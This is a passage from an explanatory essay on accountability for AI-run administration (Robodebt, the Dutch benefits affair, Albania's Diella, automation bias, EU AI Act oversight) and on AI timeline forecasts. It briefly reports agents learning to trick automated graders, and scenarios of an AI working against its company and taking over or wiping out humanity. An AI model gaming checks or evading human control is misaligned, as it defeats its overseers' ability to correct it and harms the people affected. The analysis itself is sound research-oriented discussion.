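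In the model, an agent's autonomy is the fraction of its actions that its supervisor would hardly ever have chosen herself, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that are independent of hers. If these are 80% and 90%, its autonomy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The group's autonomy, Λ (lambda), is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individuals:

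- Only those who helped to cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share of the responsibility can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The proof takes three steps. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so nobody else can have a share. Each member has to predict what autonomous agents will do, and the model limits anyone's foresight of the outcome to 1 − Λ. In a loop with n members, the shares can therefore add up to no more than n(1 − Λ). This total is less than 100% whenever

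Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is about 0.67 for the three members of the ambulance loop. If Λ is 0.72, each can have at most 28% of the responsibility, so together they have at most 84%, and at least 16% belongs to no one. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. More audits would not help unless they made the agents less autonomous. But the result applies only to loops, so the county could avoid it by not letting the forecasting agent learn from the dispatcher's decisions.

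The argument depends mostly on the requirement about foresight, which causes trouble even without machines. Suppose a hunter fires into a bush, knowing there is a 10% chance of hitting somebody, and hits a man. She acted alone, so she must have all the responsibility for the shares to add up to 100%. But she could foresee the outcome with a probability of only 10%, so the model gives her at most 10% of the responsibility and assigns the other 90% to nobody. Most people would blame her entirely. The requirement treats the probability of a harm as a share of the blame for it, but people are often wholly to blame for unlikely harms.

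This also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. The proof assumes that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%. If the dispatcher and both agents each put the chance of a death that night at one in a thousand, the total is 0.3%, however little autonomy the agents have.

The link between autonomy and foresight is doubtful too. An agent's individual moves can be unpredictable while their overall result is easy to predict. If the service left at least one village uncovered almost every night, everybody could foresee that with 95% confidence without being able to predict a single move. The limit of 1 − Λ would then be wrong, and people could bear enough responsibility for the harm. So the threshold is not a reliable guide to which real systems have a responsibility gap. The paper's 3,000 simulated groups test whether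 the formulas agree with one another, not whether they describe real organisations, as Tibebu and Shemtaga say. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that if people deserve blame only for what they could foresee, autonomous agents will cause some harms for which people deserve too little blame.

### Liability without a guilty person

The law does not always require foresight. Under strict liability, a company that stores explosives has to pay for the damage they cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. Such a law could make the county or its supplier pay the widow without anyone having to work out who should have foreseen her husband's death. The theorem would not apply because the law drops the requirement about foresight, and Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that dropping requirements is one way to avoid the theorem.

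Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for its employees' wrongs, is harder to apply to AI. It normally requires an employee to have done something wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Courts or legislators would have to treat an AI agent's actions as those of the organisation that uses it.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised directive on product liability, which covers software, including AI. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as losing a benefit because a government's software wrongly cancelled it.

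Strict liability would close much of the gap in compensation and give companies a reason to prevent the harms they are best placed to foresee. It would do less for a widow who wants an explanation. It would also be a weaker deterrent for governments, which pay damages with taxpayers' money, so the officials responsible may lose nothing.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, was much simpler than the ambulance agents. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. She would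 appear to owe the government money, and she would have to prove otherwise with old payslips.

Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but the automated scheme was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. According to the Federal Court, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled against it in several cases. The department did not challenge these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them, so most other people with false debts never heard about them. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court.

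Holding people to account took much longer. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the time and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Most had already left the service and could not be penalised. The few who remained received penalties such as fines and demotions. The code does not apply to ministers. A 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

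### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why they scored high.

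The software caused only part of the harm. If officials found even a small mistake, such as a missing signature, they often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Even with an accurate, unbiased model, some parents would have faced ruinous debts over trivial errors.

The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in August 2017. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, and the whole government followed in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice". The political penalty was unusually heavy, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new government a year later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution.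 The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and many of them were still waiting for full compensation.

In both affairs, there were people who could fairly have answered for the harm, so neither involved the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, and officials in both countries received warnings. But the institutions that should have held people to account were slow or lacked the power. More autonomous AI would add to this problem by giving officials a better excuse, because they could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have known what the system would do.

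### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have gone much further than either country. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has no legal power to make decisions. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person and that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella. AI World quotes the article of the decree that makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. On paper, Rama answers for whatever Diella does, so there is no responsibility gap.

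Diella has not done much so far. An IT specialist told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and there was no evidence that it made decisions. By late 2026 the government was still preparing it to take part in public purchasing. Albania's Media and Information Agency promises in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology will support every stage of the process while people continue to make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, is aiming for autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

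Rama said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, which is less reassuring than the promise about human decisions. Under most AI laws, people are supposed to supervise the machine, but this plan would reverse those roles. An official who awarded a bad contract could point out that Diella had raised no objection.

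Somebody also has to set the rules that Diella applies. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Neither has been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. But the case shows the limits of Rama's promise, because the people who configure the software can still be bribed.

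### A person who gives the final approval

The usual answer to worries about accountability is to have a person make the final decision. This helps only if that person might notice a mistake and reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends, makes that less likely.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how a computer aid affected people's monitoring in a simulated flight task. Participants with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while participants without it noticed 97% of the same events. Both groups had working instruments that showed these events, but the participants with the aid had apparently stopped watching the instruments closely.

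Even experts can defer too much to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. In other tasks, people reject good advice too often, so a rule that simply puts a person in charge could lead to bad advice being accepted or good advice being rejected.

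A careful reviewer can do more harm than good if the AI system she checks is usually right. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions about benefits and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer catches half of the wrong decisions but also overturns 2% of the right ones. She corrects 50 mistakes and adds 198, which leaves 248, whereas approving every decision would have left 100. If all mistakes are equally serious, she does more good than harm only if she overturns fewer than about one in 200 of the right decisions.

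In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can then make matters worse, because the promise of a human check lets governments adopt software they could not otherwise defend and shifts blame from those who chose the software to those who operate it.

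The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Responsibility can also shift from people to AI, as when Andon Labs credited its AI shop manager with a dismissal that its own staff had prompted.

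Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, show by experiment that the planned human oversight works, and let the public review its case. In Robodebt, such an experiment might have shown how rarely people could find their old payslips, but it could not have replaced honest legal advice, which the government already had.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

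The EU's main law on AI addresses automation bias, at least in its wording. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or decisions about public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. When a system identifies a person by biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

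An overseer can be aware of a bias and still have it, and the article sets no minimum for how many of a machine's mistakes she should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, and therefore hard to test whether a company complies. One could slip deliberate errors into an overseer's work and count how many she finds, as airport security staff do with fake weapons in luggage scans. In the ambulance service, such a test would soon show whether the dispatcher was reading the moves she approved.

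None of these rules on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

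Governments may have even longer. Cooley, a law firm, lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems on the market before the rules began. A benefits office could therefore keep using old software for years after a private employer had to comply.

### Logs, audits, appeals and insurance

Other safeguards do not depend on someone spotting a mistake as it happens. Robodebt is a useful test of these safeguards because some were available but did not stop it.

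| Safeguard | What it can provide | What it needs | What happened in Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | A record of what the system did and who approved it | Somebody with the time and the right to read them | The method was no secret; the dispute was over whether it was lawful |
| Audits | Patterns across thousands of decisions | Honest access, and an auditor who doesn't depend on the organisation | The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but departments misled the office |
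| Appeals | A correction for one person | A simple procedure, and rulings that others can use | Claimants won, but almost nobody else found out |
| Insurance | Money for victims, and higher prices for riskier systems | Losses that don't all arrive together | The government paid out of taxes |

Logs mostly help the other safeguards work. A log might show that the dispatcher approved the fatal move in two seconds, along with 40 others in the same ten minutes. This would be a good reason to look at her workload instead of blaming her. The EU's AI Act will make organisations keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That is short, given that Robodebt ran for three years before the government gave in.

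An audit could find patterns that no single log shows, such as villages waiting twice as long as towns for an ambulance. It could also close part of the gap in active responsibility, because looking for such patterns would be somebody's job. Its main weakness is that the audited organisation usually controls the evidence, as the departments did in Australia and Anthropic did when it removed confidential material from METR's published assessment.

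Appeals are the only one of the four that the person harmed can start. They came closest to stopping Robodebt, and would probably have stopped it two years earlier if the tribunal's rulings had been public. A simple improvement would be to suspend any system that lost more than a certain share of its appeals until auditors found out why. Appeals are much less useful to someone who doesn't know that software made the decision, and they are no use to the man in the village.

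Insurance works well when failures are independent. If 10,000 ambulance services each have a 1% chance of a serious claim in a given year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 70 or more than 130. If the services all use the same AI model and it has a hidden fault, there may be no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. By November 2025, several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies.

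The fewer models a global management system relied on, the more it would worsen this problem. Governments would probably have to act as insurers of last resort, as they do for nuclear accidents, which would give them a strong reason to require audits and several suppliers. But if a government's own ministries depended on the same model, its payments and tax collection might fail in the same week.

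## How likely such a system is, and when it might come

Nobody seems to have directly estimated the chance that a global management system will come into being, but forecasters have estimated when parts of it might arrive, such as AI that could do every job. They use written scenarios, surveys of experts and extrapolated trends.

A written scenario follows one possible future step by step. It can show what that future would involve and whether its parts fit together, but not how likely it is. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a jointly managed world needs four independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of getting all four is about 24%. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to its economic scenarios and uses them only to compare where different assumptions lead.

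A survey shows what experts believe and how much they disagree, though experts on AI may know little about how governments change. Extending a measured trend gives a precise date, but the date is right only if the trend continues and the forecaster has measured the right thing.

### Scenarios of work and management

The "mixed bag" scenario in the Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) is one of the closest matches to a world that people and machines manage together. In it, AI learns to do almost anything in the 2030s but replaces people more slowly than enthusiasts expected. Unions and some entrepreneurs push for machines that help workers, and people without incomes can't buy what fully automated factories make. By 2050, two billion people have employers and another two billion work for themselves, with AI agents that find customers and negotiate contracts.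 A billion work in the informal economy, and a billion are unemployed or between jobs. A shared online system keeps forecasts and risk assessments up to date, rather like Heylighen's global brain, but there is no world regulator for science and technology.

The network's other two scenarios differ mainly in how well governments prepare. In one, governments have no plan when unemployment soars in the 2030s, and political order breaks down. In the other, they phase in basic incomes, and most people choose their own work.

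The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, looks only as far as 2029. CFG's *The future of AI*, also known as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Big AI", people set the objectives and AI agents carry out long tasks, but the agents still make enough mistakes to need human partners. A few companies own the agents. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth and leave many human workers behind. In the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

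*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much shorter period of joint management. In January 2027, every researcher at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, starts managing a team of AI agents. By June, most of the researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, and some do harm by micromanaging. By September, the staff know about as much of what the AI is doing as a board of directors knows about its company. The rest of the economy has changed less. In October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. The scenario then has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system that may be working against the company. The system's successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other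 ending, the company slows down.

In a 2023 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Eric Saund expects people to stay essentially in control until 2040 and only then to start seriously imagining an AI-run world. He thinks handing control to AI before about 2080 would not be the "graceful handoff" his essay discusses.

| Scenario | What people do | How long people and machines manage together |
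|---|---|---|
| Mixed bag | Four billion have employers or work for themselves | Still doing so in 2050 |
| Big AI | Set objectives for agents and catch their mistakes | Still doing so in 2029 |
| Race ending | Manage AI agents, then mostly watch them | About five months for most staff at the leading company |
| Graceful handoff | Use AI as a tool for cooperation and competition | At least until 2040 |

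So these writers disagree more about how long people and machines will manage things together than about whether they will. Even a deliberate slowdown might not keep most people in work. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, sets out a recommended course. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Yet only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That world would not meet the definition of a global management system used so far, because most people would not work inside it.

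### How to generate scenarios from a list of factors

Scenario writers tend to explore futures they already have in mind. One remedy is to list the factors that matter, combine them in every possible way and discard the combinations that make no sense. For a managed world, the factors might be whether it has one centre, whether most people work in it and whether voters can change its goals. Three yes-or-no factors like these give eight combinations, and ten would give 1,024.

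*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applied this method to the next thousand years to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. Three of its factors were whether resources are scarce or plentiful, whether power belongs to one, a few, all or none, and whether society is hierarchical, which gave 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. Another five factors about technology, such as whether anybody plans its development, had 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations, making 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible worlds in total.

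The researchers then scored every pair of options for consistency and discarded the poor matches, such as a single ruler in a society without hierarchy. This left 3 social and 11 technological combinations, which could be paired to make 33 worlds. The researchers kept the 16 worlds that passed a yes-or-no check of whether their social and technological parts suited each other, then merged similar ones, leaving 10.

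One ruler governs in one of the ten worlds, a few rulers govern in four, and everybody governs in five. This doesn't mean shared power has a 50% chance, because the count depends on how strictly the researchers scored each pair, and they were stricter about technology than about society. They assign no probabilities and accept that others could describe the same worlds differently.

The scoring can also remove futures that deserve attention. Everybody shares power in all the remaining worlds with plentiful resources. The list leaves out a world in which machines produce plenty but a few people rule, although this is close to what Davidson and his co-authors fear from AI-enabled coups.

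### What experts expect

The questions in expert surveys are often too vague to show when such a system might come. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports that 82% of the experts surveyed expect AI to play a "significantly larger role" in people's lives and key social functions within ten years. Someone who expects a chatbot in every classroom could agree with that, as could someone who expects AI to run the government. The survey was also unscientific, according to The Center Square, a news service. The organisers invited more than 4,000 experts and 386 responded, and people who think AI is important were probably more likely to respond.

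*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

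Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two median dates must therefore come largely from the wording. People may picture a spreadsheet when they read "task" and a surgeon when they read "occupation". The form of the question also mattered, since researchers given a year and asked for a probability implied later dates than those given a probability and asked for a year.

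The answers also changed quickly. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% dates were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 respondents had not seen an AI agent do a day's programming, so these figures are old for this field. Even newer answers would not show when a jointly managed world might arrive, because respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

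### From one day's work to one year's

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models' horizon at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the number of months until the horizon reaches H hours is

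3.6 × log₂(H/27).

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching that horizon would take 2.6 doublings, or between 9 and 10 months, which would be September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon and would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, which would be autumn 2028.

The dates depend heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Months until a 167-hour horizon | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon |
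|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| 5 months | 13 | 31 |
| 7 months | 18 | 43 |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives METR's earlier estimate as seven months and predicts that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large part of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The November figure still amounts to a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

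An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon were half as long, every date in the first row would be 3.6 months later. But performance on long tasks is hard to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for one leading model in early 2026 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, the horizon takes 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

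The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite horizon would. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, reaching full automation in spring 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported, the date would be autumn 2027. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2, which would put the date in spring 2029, though METR thought its method made the figure too low.

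### Why a longer time horizon does not date a managed world

Most of METR's tasks still involve software, which may be a special case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's newer tasks support this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a minister's work is closer to these tasks than to repairing a program.

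A 50% success rate is also far too low for most management. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, one with a 167-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 2.4 hours or less. With the present 27-hour horizon, the limit would be about 23 minutes. A company could run a task several times and keep a successful result, but only if someone could identify it.

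Institutions also add delay. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until about 1920, as the economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around the motors. AI should spread faster, because companies can rent it over the internet and use it to help with the redesign. Governments are still slow, however. Albania presented its AI minister in 2025 and hopes to use it in public purchasing in autumn 2027. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* therefore treats adoption, including how much autonomy people will grant AI, as an uncertainty separate from what AI can do.

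Slow adoption would delay a managed world, but it could also make the joint stage last longer. If AI could do a ministry's work by 2028 and the law required officials to sign its decisions until 2040, people and machines would formally share the work for at least twelve years.

### A forecast that keeps moving

AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. At that time, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches people at nearly everything, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported later dates, with autonomous programming likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from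 late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change in forecasts came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that replaces the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

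Their main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (roughly 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so the part due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues checked their result with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 or 2028. Some of these used Anthropic's own ratings or its employees' estimates, so their errors may be correlated, which makes their agreement weaker support than it appears.

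Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Paul Christiano argued with Critch in 2021 about whether automated companies would abandon their owners. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, though its survey of reactions also includes many sceptics. If Christiano is right and nobody intervenes, there may be no time for a jointly managed world to form.

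### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of automation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also studied management, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1985 they were still far from this. More recently, in CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls by late 2026 for lack of data and investment. The scenario was right that programming agents would become routine and learn to trick automated graders, but METR's measurements show no stall.

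Cotra's record shows how hard it is to judge even a forecast for the same year. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by December, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. A model with a horizon of about 12 hours appeared within weeks, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative. By November the horizon was 27 hours, close to her prediction. METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

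*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of technology fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, and the August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They were grading their own forecast, but they also recorded misses, such as China not having merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as the scenario predicted. The Millennium Project's 2018 scenario did better on technology than on the economy. It described specialised AI spreading widely around 2025, which is close, but it also described a devastating world recession in 2021, when the world economy grew by about 6% as it recovered from the pandemic.

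Predictions about jobs have a worse record than predictions about what machines can do. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later the country had about 20 million more jobs. Their estimate was of what would be technically possible, though many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment. The two decades are also not over yet. Call-centre work has declined slightly since then.

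In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, predicting that AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. The study in which AI was more accurate than 78% of 227 radiologists suggests that his prediction about AI's accuracy was roughly right. But in 2025, American hospitals were struggling to find enough radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, hospitals wanted more scans as scans became easier to get, and the law still required a doctor's signature.
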